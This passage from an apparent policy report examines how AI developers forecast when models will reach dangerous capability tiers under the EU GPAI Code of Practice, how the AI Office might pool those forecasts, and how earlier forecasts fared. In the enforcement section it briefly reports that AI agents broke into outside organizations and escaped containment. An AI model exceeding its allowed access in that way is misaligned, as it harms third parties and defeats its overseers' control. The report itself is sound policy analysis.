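| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | In force December 2025 | None known | Tests at set times | Weak safety buffer |
| Mistral AI | No policy in METR's December 2025 survey | None known | None known | Silence |

The evidence that a developer has published no estimate is strongest for OpenAI, whose two public frameworks contain no dates for reaching a tier. For Google DeepMind, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, "none known" is a weaker finding because it relies on comparisons by METR and the Future of Life Institute from late 2025, and a company may have added an estimate since then. California has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, which gave several of them a reason to rewrite theirs.

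### METR's nine common elements

METR lists nine elements that the twelve policies share, and forecasting is not one of them. The nine are capability thresholds, protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), safeguards for released models, conditions for halting release, conditions for halting development, testing that draws out a model's full abilities, the timing of tests, accountability, and policy updates.

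METR had published its template with blanks for timing estimates four months earlier, so it knew about them. If most developers had been publishing such estimates, METR would probably have included them in its list.

METR's list covers only common elements, so individual policies may contain forecasting language that the list omits. Version 2 of OpenAI's policy has several such phrases. The nearest element on the list is the timing of tests, which METR found in nine of the twelve policies. It concerns when a company will test its models, not when it expects them to become dangerous.

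### What the unpublished versions may contain

Developers can leave their timing estimates out of the public versions of their frameworks, because the Code requires them to publish only a summary, and only where needed. The full versions that the AI Office holds could therefore include unpublished dates, probabilities and reasons.

Judging by OpenAI's public tiers and ratings, its full version should estimate when the company will reach Tier 3 for CBRN weapons and the next tier for loss of control. OpenAI would have to define another tier for cyber attack and harmful manipulation before it could give estimates for those risks.

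A company may have good reasons to keep private the date it expects to reach the next tier. The date could help competitors guess when its next large training run will finish. Anthropic redacts parts of its public roadmap to protect intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections, but gives the full version to all full-time employees and its board.

The public documents are still weak evidence of how good any private estimates are. In 2023 OpenAI described a team, a method and a schedule for forecasting, but it no longer describes any of them. It may have all three internally, but if it doesn't, its estimates probably rest on the judgment of whoever prepares the EU filing. People outside the company and the AI Office can't find out which is true and have no published date to plan around.

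## How the EU AI Office receives, pools and uses the estimates

The AI Office can read the full estimates that signatories leave out of their public frameworks, but no public evidence shows that it has used any of them. It has discussed pooling them into one forecast, which could go to hospitals, banks and national governments that can't see the individual estimates. How much these groups could learn from the forecast depends mostly on the questions the developers answer.

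### From the developer to the AI Office

Under Measure 1.4 of the Code, a developer must give the AI Office unredacted access to its safety framework, including the timing estimates, within five business days of confirming it. Samwald and colleagues count a framework as confirmed once it has the approvals the company's own procedures require. A new estimate therefore stays inside the company until management approves it. If Larkfield's researchers decide in March that tier 3 is a year closer than they thought, but management doesn't approve the new framework until June, the Office finds out in June.

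A developer must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Delivery can take another five business days, so the Office should have the estimates at least a week before release, which is enough time to read them but not to build a new test.

Developers may redact a Model Report where national security law requires it. Measure 1.4 has no such exception for frameworks, so a developer would have trouble complying if its government classified the developer's forecasts of cyber capabilities.

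The Model Report, which includes an outlook for the next six months, can also arrive late. If the Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. The interim report must justify accepting the risk and describe major changes in the risk landscape, such as a newly discovered way to improve capabilities, but it can leave out the six-month outlook. If it does, the Office can't check the outlook against the timing estimate until the full report arrives.

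### Who else can see an estimate

According to one of the Code's recitals, the AI Office will handle the information it receives in line with Article 78 of the AI Act. That article requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, but it still allows warnings and exchanges of information with national authorities. The Office could probably tell EU governments to prepare for stronger cyber attacks next year without naming the company whose estimate prompted the warning.

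Article 78 also requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it, which could make it harder to compare old estimates with later events. The Office would have a good argument for keeping the old estimates, because a developer's past estimates are some of the best evidence of how far to trust its new ones.

The same recital treats statements about future plans as subject to change. A developer must still update the date if its plans change, because it has to keep its framework up to date.

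Measure 10.2 requires a developer to publish a summary of its framework only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the developer can remove sensitive commercial information. It doesn't have to publish a summary if each of its models is about as safe as, or safer than, a reference model that meets the Code's criteria. The measure lists topics that a public summary of a Model Report must include, but none for a summary of a framework, so a developer can leave out its estimates without breaking any specific rule.

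A hospital could argue that publishing a date is necessary, since it can't reduce its risk without knowing when stronger attacks are likely. The developer could answer that the date would reveal its training schedule. A rough estimate, such as "more likely than not within two years", would address most of both concerns, because it would help a hospital plan its budget without revealing to competitors which month a training run ends.

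### The plan for a common set of questions

The AI Office chairs a Taskforce of signatories, which the European Commission says is meant to make them apply the Code consistently. The Taskforce discussed timing estimates at its third meeting, on March 27, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make predictions more accurate, introduced the topic. The idea was for signatories to answer a common set of questions twice a year, and for their answers to be aggregated and anonymized. Signatories asked about the frequency and what the exercise would mean for compliance. The AI Office promised to come back with a concrete approach.

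The duty to estimate has been in the Code since July 2025, although Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes it as a proposal made at this meeting. Only the plan for developers to forecast together was new. According to the article, the pooled forecasts would cover trends in computing power, algorithmic efficiency and data. These forecasts would help each developer make its own estimate, but they wouldn't give a date for reaching any tier.

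Collecting estimates twice a year is frequent enough for planning but too infrequent for urgent warnings. OpenAI gave its first public warning about Astra on August 7 and rated it Critical on September 1. With rounds in March and September, the first would have come before the warning and the second after the rating. The Office could fix this by asking developers to report between rounds as well, for example whenever their probability for the coming year doubles.

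The Code's wording makes it fairly clear that using pooled forecasts is optional, so a signatory could skip the questions without breaking the Code. A signatory that answered them would still have to give the Office its own estimate, but could save work by copying its answers into its framework and adding the reasons.

The Taskforce met again on July 17, 2026, and discussed copyright, how monitoring released models can help assess risk, and "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer reconsider its safety approach when competitors deploy possibly unsafe models. Neither CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) nor its *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* mentions forecasts. The meeting ended with an overview of current initiatives, which may have included the forecasting plan. More than eight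 months after the March meeting, there is no sign of a published approach.

Marginal-risk clauses are a reason to be careful with pooled forecasts. A company that learns its rivals expect to reach a dangerous tier within months may prepare to use its clause, or may speed up its own development. The AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

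### The arithmetic of pooling

Suppose four developers give probabilities of 20%, 50%, 80% and 90% for reaching their next cyber tier within a year. The simplest way to pool them is to take the mean, which is 60%. The median, halfway between the two middle answers, is 65%.

Forecasters often use a third method, the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the four answers become 0.25, 1, 4 and 9. Their product is 9, and the fourth root of 9 is about 1.73. Converted back to a probability, that is 1.73/2.73, or about 63%.

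The methods' results differ more when one developer is nearly certain. The table shows the results if the most confident developer answers 99% instead of 90%.

| Method | 20%, 50%, 80%, 90% | 20%, 50%, 80%, 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60% | 62% |
| Median | 65% | 65% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 63% | 76% |

The geometric mean gives more weight to near-certain estimates, which is useful if the developer has good evidence but harmful if the developer is overconfident. It also fails if anyone answers 0%, because the pooled figure is then 0% whatever the others answer. For a group this small, the median is probably the safest headline figure.

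But the choice of method changes the original result by only five percentage points. A much larger problem is that each developer defines its own tiers. The developer that answered 20% may have defined its next tier as the ability to disable a national power grid, while the one that answered 90% may have set its next tier just above what its current model can do. The 60% is then an average of the probabilities of four different events and isn't an estimate for any one of them.

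A common tier would solve only part of this problem, because each developer would still be estimating for its own models. The mean of 60% would be the chance that a typical developer reaches the tier within the year. Multiplying it by four gives the expected number of developers that do so, 2.4.

A hospital mostly needs to know when the first developer will reach the tier. If the four estimates are accurate, the chance that at least one developer reaches it can't be lower than the highest estimate, 90%. If the outcomes were independent, the chance would be 1 − (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1), or 99.2%. Developers use similar chips and methods, so the outcomes aren't independent, and the true figure is probably between the two. A hospital that read "60%" in a press release would badly underestimate that chance.

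This calculation depends heavily on the most confident developer being right. That is a weakness, because pooling is useful partly for reducing the effect of one company's mistake. In this example, though, another developer answered 80%, so the chance that someone reaches the tier would be at least 80% even without the 90% answer.

The Office could instead ask all four when any developer will first reach the tier. Averaging would then make more sense, because they would all be forecasting the same event. But each developer knows little about the others' plans, and the average would give too little weight to the one that knows it is close. Asking both questions would also let the Office check the answers for consistency, since a developer that gives 90% for its own model can't sensibly give less than 90% for the industry.

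### Making the answers comparable

A usable question needs a fixed event, a fixed date and an agreed test. One such question is "What is the probability that by the end of 2027 your company will have a model, released or not, that succeeds half the time at attacks that would take an outside expert 160 hours?" Two companies could answer this even if one calls the level Tier 3 and the other calls it Critical. The drafters removed a comparable scale from the Code, and a common set of questions would partly replace it.

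Agreeing on how to test models may be the hardest part of pooling the estimates. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from October 2026, finds that developers' biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. If two companies can't agree on whether their current models help novices, pooling their forecasts of future models won't produce a meaningful number.

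GovAI recommends that developers report biological uplift (how much a model improves someone's ability to cause harm) in a standard format and tie each capability threshold to a named response. The second recommendation suggests another way for the Office to pool forecasts, which is to ask each developer when it expects to need a particular safeguard, such as a stated level of protection against theft of its models. Developers could answer even if they never agreed on tiers, and their answers would show how soon the safeguard has to be ready.

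### Anonymity among a few companies

Few developers could take part, probably no more than 15, so removing the names may not hide who gave which answer.

Suppose Larkfield gave the 20% answer in the example, and the AI Office publishes only the mean of 60%. Larkfield can work out that its three competitors' answers add up to 220%, an average of about 73%. If a fifth developer joins in the next round and the mean falls to 56%, everyone can calculate that the newcomer answered 40%, provided the others didn't change their answers.

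Asking every developer about the same tier could also reveal a powerful model that a company has not announced. A developer that has already reached the tier has to answer 100% or drop out, and either would be noticeable in a group of five.

The Office could make estimates harder to attribute to individual developers by publishing only rounded figures, requiring a minimum number of participants, or waiting a few months before publishing, but each of these makes the forecast less useful. The highest estimate is the most useful one for a hospital, but also the easiest to attribute, since people in the industry usually have a good idea of who is ahead. A broad statement such as "the probability that at least one developer will reach this level within a year is above 80%" would keep most of the value and reveal less.

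The anonymity would protect companies from each other and from the public. The Office already receives named estimates in the frameworks, so it could pool these into a forecast today without requesting anything new, although the differences between tiers would make the forecast hard to interpret. If an independent body collected the anonymous answers, the Office could also compare them with the named estimates. If the named estimates averaged 35% and the anonymous answers to the same question averaged 60%, that would suggest that some developers were giving the Office lower estimates than they believed.

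### Competition law

EU competition law restricts the information competitors may share about their future plans, because sharing it can help them coordinate. Timing estimates could count as such information, since they give clues to launch dates. Companies that shared their estimates directly with each other would therefore be taking a legal risk, even if they did so for safety reasons.

Having the AI Office as chair wouldn't remove that risk. Samwald and colleagues encourage developers to share information relevant to systemic risk, but only in compliance with other EU law. Sending an estimate to the Office is much safer than sending it to a competitor, and publishing a properly aggregated figure is safer than circulating individual answers. This is another reason to have an independent body collect the answers and to keep individual dates out of Taskforce discussions.

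Regulators and statistical agencies in many industries collect confidential figures from competing companies and publish totals, so the law is not a good reason for the Office to avoid pooling altogether. However, the small number of companies limits how much detail the Office can publish.

### What the AI Office could do with an estimate

The table separates what the Office may do with timing estimates from what it has said it will do with them. There is no documented case of the Office using an estimate in any of these ways.

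| Possible use | Legal basis or power | Stated intention for estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled forecast | Code lets developers use one; no duty to take part | Concrete approach promised in March 2026 |
| Preparing tests and staff | Power to evaluate models | None known |
| Guidance on good estimates | Power to issue guidance | None known |
| Questioning a developer about late safeguards | Power to request information; Measure 4.2 for signatories | None known |
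| Fines, restrictions and recalls | Powers under the AI Act since August 2, 2026 | None known |

The most straightforward use of the estimates is in preparing tests. The Office and two other members of an international network of AI safety institutes ran tests of AI agents' cyber abilities in 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). In November 2026 it asked for experts to join a workshop on evaluating models with systemic risk, according to the Commission's *Call for participants*. If three developers expect to reach their next cyber tier within a year and none expects to reach its next biological tier before 2029, the Office should probably hire cybersecurity experts before virologists. It could make that choice even with quite imprecise estimates.

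The Office could improve the estimates by issuing guidance, without a new Code. Signatories have to sign any updated text again and can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so the Office can't impose a stricter duty on them just by updating the Code. But according to one of the Code's recitals, developers must interpret the safety chapter in line with the Office's guidance on the AI Act. The Office could, for instance, state that a thirteen-year range with a one-line explanation is not a sufficient estimate.

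The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a recent model for such guidance. It interprets Commitment 8, which covers who in a company is responsible for managing risk, and includes a detailed checklist. The Commission is not known to have published a similar checklist for timing estimates, but one could include probabilities at fixed dates, the test that determines whether a model has reached the tier, and the next planned training run.

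The Office could also use an estimate to question a developer whose safeguards are behind schedule. The Code doesn't require developers to say when their safeguards will be ready, so the Office should ask that first. If Larkfield says its safeguards will be ready three months after the date it expects to reach tier 3, the Office has time to address the gap.

That question has some importance because Measure 4.2 covers risks that are unacceptable or foreseeably soon will be. Before going further, the developer must keep the model off the market or restrict it as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again.

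Larkfield could reasonably object that the measure concerns a particular model, so a forecast about a model that Larkfield hasn't started training doesn't trigger the measure. It could also reasonably object that "soon" is undefined, since three months would probably count but a year is debatable. Even if the model now in training is the one Larkfield expects to reach tier 3, Larkfield may not have to stop immediately, because the risk of a half-trained model may still be acceptable. The Office could then ask which test result would make Larkfield stop, because a commitment to stop at that result would be more useful than the date.

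### Enforcement since August 2026

On September 11, 2026, a Commission spokesperson said the AI Office could evaluate models, demand that developers reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

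A dishonest answer to the Office could lead to such a fine, although a missing or vague estimate would not do so directly. The AI Act allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to formal requests for information. If the Office formally asked for Larkfield's internal forecasts, for example, Larkfield could be fined for sending only the range "2027 to 2040" when its researchers had told management to expect tier 3 in 2027. The Code also requires developers to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the Office on request, so Larkfield would have trouble claiming that it had no records.

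The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, and asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Those duties include assessing systemic risks, so a question about when developers expect to reach higher risk tiers would have been relevant, but there is no public evidence that the Office asked one.

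The AI Office later sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into outside organizations. The companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts appointed in June 2026, contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, these questions covered every case in which a model had escaped containment, any effects on the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

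These questions are about past events and the response to them. It would also be useful to ask whether each company had expected its models to be capable of such break-ins by the summer, and what date, if any, its framework had given. The Office may already have the answer in its files. A company whose own estimate showed that it expected the capability would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the danger.

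Formal proceedings against both companies could begin in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Faisal. The reported cases are about the escaped agents, not timing estimates.

The Office has also begun to brief other EU bodies on the pace of AI progress. On November 16 it gave the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which includes companies and civil society groups, an overview of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Two days later the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, discussed the same topics (European Commission, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*, 2026). Neither account mentions developers' estimates. A pooled forecast would suit such a briefing because the Office could share it with governments and civil society without disclosing any company's plans. The Board next meets in early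 March 2027, almost a year after the Taskforce first discussed the idea.

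## How earlier forecasts of dangerous capabilities turned out

Only the AI Office can check the timing estimates that developers file under the Code, but many people have publicly put dates or probabilities on similar events. Most outside forecasters expected dangerous capabilities to arrive later than they did. Developers were right when they warned that a tier was close, but they gave no dates and warned only four to twenty weeks before launch. All of these forecasts are hard to score because developers often don't know whether a model has reached a tier.

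### Hacking and AI research scores

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted in February 2025 how well AI agents would score on three benchmarks in January 2026. Cybench contains hacking challenges from professional competitions, SWE-bench Verified contains real software problems, and RE-Bench contains open-ended machine-learning research tasks, on which a score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. The researchers extended the trend in models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, and converted those ratings into benchmark scores.

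Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 87%, a little above the actual 80.9%. The forecast for Cybench was 66%, far below the actual 82%. On RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 0.73 in January 2026 and 1, the human baseline, around December 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 1.13 by the end of 2025, in an evaluation covering five of the seven tasks.

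Pimpale and colleagues had pointed out the likely reasons in advance. They fitted their trend mostly to models from before companies began training models to reason at length, and warned that this might make the forecasts too conservative. Few people had yet tried to get the best possible Cybench scores out of existing models, so past results understated what those models could do.

The forecast's 95% range for reaching a score of 1 on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033. The actual date fell within that range, near the early end, but a range of nearly eight years would have given a regulator almost no help in deciding whom to hire.

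Epoch AI analyzed forecasts from 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey about what 2025 would bring. Most came through the Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Although half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, their median forecasts for RE-Bench and for FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, were almost exactly right. Their median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, 88%, was too high, and their forecast for Cybench, 62%, was 20 points too low.

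Some respondents had assumed that companies would avoid reporting high Cybench scores because they might attract scrutiny. Respondents were also overconfident about this benchmark. The ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result did so only 70% of the time, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

Forecasts from a statistical trend and from a crowd of enthusiasts were both slightly too high for software engineering and much too low for hacking. Progress in hacking was probably just unusually fast in 2025, and a developer using either method at the time would also have underestimated it.

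### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Experts made a much larger error in biology. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments (*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*). The median answer was after 2030, according to the abstract of the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The Institute and its partner SecureBio ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the virologists by April 2025.

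The milestone was reached within months of the survey, so the forecast was more than five years too late. The same experts thought this milestone would raise the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. A health ministry that planned around their date would have started preparing for that fivefold increase at least five years late.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about laboratory work, where AI helped less than most of them expected. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran a randomized trial in which novices attempted molecular biology tasks, some with AI and some with only the internet. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the results. The median forecaster also underestimated how hard the work was without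 AI, predicting that 12% of the novices in that group would succeed at three core tasks, when only 7% did.

Scale Labs and its partners, by contrast, found that novices with AI beat trained experts on several biology tasks done on a computer. A novice who gets excellent advice from a model still has to carry it out with real cells and equipment. Someone who forecasts the biology tier from written tests will therefore get a much earlier date than someone who waits for novices to succeed in a laboratory.

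### Which forecasters were too slow

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) is the most recent broad comparison and scores 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that developments company leaders predicted within six months took six to 18 months.

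Many of these forecasts come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI progress. Most of those asked expected AI to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and models reached that level in April. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but models reached 94% by September. The Digest's respondents, mostly junior AI enthusiasts, did better on this benchmark than the LEAP panel, which included experts and superforecasters. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%.

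AI researchers appear to have made the largest error Todd describes. In December 2024, more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published in 2025, predicted that models would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year, but the best score was 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. At those rates, a change that the scenario put a year away would take 16 to 18 months.

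The table covers only forecasts of capabilities. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic growth or employment by now.

| Forecaster | Outcome reported by | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues, February 2025 | Epoch AI | Cybench 66% in January 2026 | 82% at the end of 2025 | 16 points too low |
| Pimpale and colleagues, February 2025 | Epoch AI | SWE-bench Verified 87% in January 2026 | 80.9% at the end of 2025 | 6 points too high |
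| Pimpale and colleagues, February 2025 | Epoch AI | RE-Bench score of 1 around December 2026 | 1.13 by the end of 2025 | About a year too late |
| AI Digest survey, 421 people | Epoch AI | Cybench 62% at the end of 2025 | 82% | 20 points too low |
| Biology experts and generalist forecasters | Forecasting Research Institute | AI matches top virologists after 2030 | By April 2025 | More than five years too late |
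| LEAP panel, most answers | Todd | Three-hour tasks at 80% success by the end of 2026 | April 2026 | About eight months too late |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Todd | Major open math problem around 2054 | Apparently September 2026 | About 28 years too late, if the solution holds up |
| *AI 2027* | Lifland and Kokotajlo | SWE-bench Verified 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | About 10 points too high |

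Superforecasters are good at estimating how often events usually happen, which works well for elections and wars. AI has improved faster than its history suggested, and Todd thinks this explains many of the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. Many of Todd's own forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the faster one, and the faster trend continued.

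Company leaders' better forecasting record is a reason to ask developers for forecasts, as they see results months before anyone else does. However, the motives behind a chief executive's remark in an interview may differ from those behind an estimate filed with a regulator.

### Probabilities for OpenAI's own tiers

The AI Digest's survey also included four questions very close to the one in the Code. Respondents gave the probability that OpenAI would raise its risk level, under the tiers in its 2023 framework, in each of four areas during 2025.

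| Risk | Change | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes |
| CBRN weapons | Medium to High | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | OpenAI removed the category |

One way to grade such answers is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better. The 30% for CBRN weapons gets 0.7², or 0.49. The other two scorable answers get 0.16 and 0.12, for an average of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything.

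Three questions are too few to show that the group did no better than chance, but the result suggests that people who predict benchmark scores well can still predict risk tiers poorly. According to Epoch AI, respondents were wrong about CBRN weapons mainly because they doubted that models could give novices much practical help.

### How much notice developers gave

OpenAI warned about biology first. In its *Deep research* system card, dated February 25, 2025, it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. It expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future".

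Four months later, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) repeated that upcoming models would reach High. The company didn't give an exact timeframe, but its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach it, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). On July 17, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* announced that the company was treating the launch as High for biological and chemical risk.

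In November 2025, OpenAI reused its February sentence about current trends and the near future in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card*, this time about cyber attack. In December it published *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), the post about planning as though each new model could reach High. It then used the sentence again in the *GPT-5.2-Codex* system card. On February 5, 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyber attack.

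| OpenAI tier | Public notice | Launch at that tier | Notice before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, biology | February 25, 2025 | July 17, 2025 | 142 days |
| High, biology | June 18, 2025 | July 17, 2025 | 29 days |
| High, cyber attack | November 2025 | February 5, 2026 | Two to three months |
| High, cyber attack | December 10, 2025 | February 5, 2026 | 57 days |
| Critical, cyber attack | August 7, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 27 days |

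OpenAI was right each time, and its early warnings about High gave outsiders some time to react. A careful reader could have learned from the first case that "near future" meant about five months, and planned accordingly when OpenAI used the phrase again about cyber attacks. But the warnings had no dates, so they were hard to get wrong. OpenAI could have defended the February sentence even if it had taken two years to reach High in biology. An estimate of "70% by the end of 2025" would have been more informative and easier to test.

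These notice periods also overstate how early OpenAI gave warning, because they end when the model launched rather than when OpenAI first had it. ChatGPT agent came out 29 days after the June post. If OpenAI already had a version with the same abilities when it published the post, it was describing an existing model, not forecasting a future one. The company ran its biology tests during training, so it may have seen early results before it wrote the post. The February notice is more likely to have been a forecast.

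For Critical, there was no advance notice at all in the Code's sense, because OpenAI already had Astra when it published its August warning.

Even the longer notice periods give people little time to prepare. OpenAI planned a biodefense summit with government researchers and nonprofits for July 2025, the same month it launched ChatGPT agent. A hospital that read the December cyber post would have had eight weeks, including the holidays, to improve its defenses.

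Anthropic gave a similar amount of notice, about three months. In February 2025, it wrote in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that there was a "substantial probability" its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards, the precautions for the third of its AI Safety Levels. It activated them when it released Claude 4 in May, because the model might help people make biological or nuclear weapons, Axios reported. "Substantial probability" is slightly more informative than "near future", since Anthropic tied it to a particular model.

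No developer is known to have published a forecast that gave a date or probability for the hacking abilities of Mythos, the model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. OpenAI gave a general warning in its December 2025 post, writing that it expected cyber misuse to be possible with "any frontier model in the industry". A bank's security team could have taken that as a reason to strengthen its defenses quickly, but could not have learned from it which company would build such a model, how capable the model would be, or when it would arrive.

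### Deciding when a model crossed a tier

OpenAI has announced first crossings of three thresholds, High in biology, High in cyber attack and Critical in cyber attack. It concluded that the model met the definition only for Critical. For biology, it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe harm. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber attack because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026).

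Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful than the system card and called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high'", according to Fortune (2026). A forecast that this would happen in February 2026 would have been correct by Altman's account, but by the system card's account nobody could yet tell whether it was.

A model can also miss a threshold by a very small margin. OpenAI used three tests for High, covering hacking-contest challenges, complete attacks on a simulated network, and how consistently a model exploits flaws in web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on the consistency test, where it scored 87% and the newer model scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges, so the difference is about one challenge. If the threshold lay between those two scores, GPT-5.2-Codex would have been the first to pass all three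 tests with slightly better luck.

OpenAI also described the High tier differently before and after a model reached it. In its December post, the tier included models that could "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies. In the February system card, OpenAI returned to the stricter definition in its framework, which a model could meet by, for example, automating whole attacks. Because helping a skilled hacker is much easier than replacing one, a model could fit the December description long before it fit the February one, and a forecaster would need to know which one applied.

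Larger changes came in April 2025, when OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* described the new version as having a sharper focus on specific risks. The new framework no longer covered persuasion, so nobody could score the survey respondents' 40% forecast. The old definition of High for CBRN weapons included models that help an expert develop a novel threat and models that help people with basic training create a known one. The new framework kept the criterion about people with basic training for biological and chemical weapons, so OpenAI's February 2025 warning could still be scored fairly.

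The meaning of a High rating changed too. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could not release a model that it still rated High after adding safeguards. The new framework lets it release a model it treats as High once it judges the safeguards sufficient. Respondents who gave 30% for CBRN weapons may have been thinking of a rating that would have blocked a model's release.

The rule for what counts as a yes can decide whether a forecaster looks good or bad. Epoch AI counted the CBRN question as a yes. If it had required definitive evidence and counted a no, the group's 30% forecast would have scored 0.09 instead of 0.49 (lower is better). The group's average across the three questions would have fallen from 0.26 to 0.12, far better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. Neither rule is wrong, since Epoch AI's measures when a developer starts to apply safeguards and the stricter one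 measures when the danger is proven.

Astra is the clearest case because OpenAI gathered direct evidence. Experts saw the model find unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and chain them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. It also gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account. But anyone scoring a forecast has to choose between August 6, when OpenAI decided that it could not rule out Critical, and September 1, when it announced that Astra met the definition. The date that matters under the Code is when OpenAI first had a model this capable. That date must be earlier than both, and OpenAI has not published it. A difference of a few weeks matters little for an estimate given in years, but it could change whether an estimate given in months counts as accurate.

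### What benchmark forecasts can tell a regulator about tiers

Forecasters have been most accurate on benchmarks, so forecasting a tier would be easier if benchmark scores determined it. They nearly did for OpenAI's High tier in cyber attack. Once a model passed all three tests, the company could no longer rule out High and applied the safeguards. A developer that had projected when its models would pass those tests could have estimated fairly well when it would declare the tier reached.

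OpenAI would not have had an estimate of when its models could actually do the damage. It calls excellent results on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High. Hacking-contest challenges test isolated skills along pre-scripted paths. The simulated network has no defenders to notice and respond to an intruder, and it lacks the clutter of a network after years of use.

The biology forecasts show the same gap. AI matched top virologists on a written test years before experts expected, but it helped novices in a laboratory less than forecasters expected. The survey respondents who doubted that models would give novices much practical help were partly right, but they lost points because OpenAI declared High without waiting for proof.

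A forecast of when a developer will declare that it has reached a higher risk tier is still useful to the AI Office, because the developer must have its safeguards ready by then. Hospitals and health ministries care more about when attacks will become more dangerous, and they should probably treat a benchmark forecast as the earliest date for that. In its three cases so far, OpenAI applied safeguards before or while it was finding out whether they were necessary.

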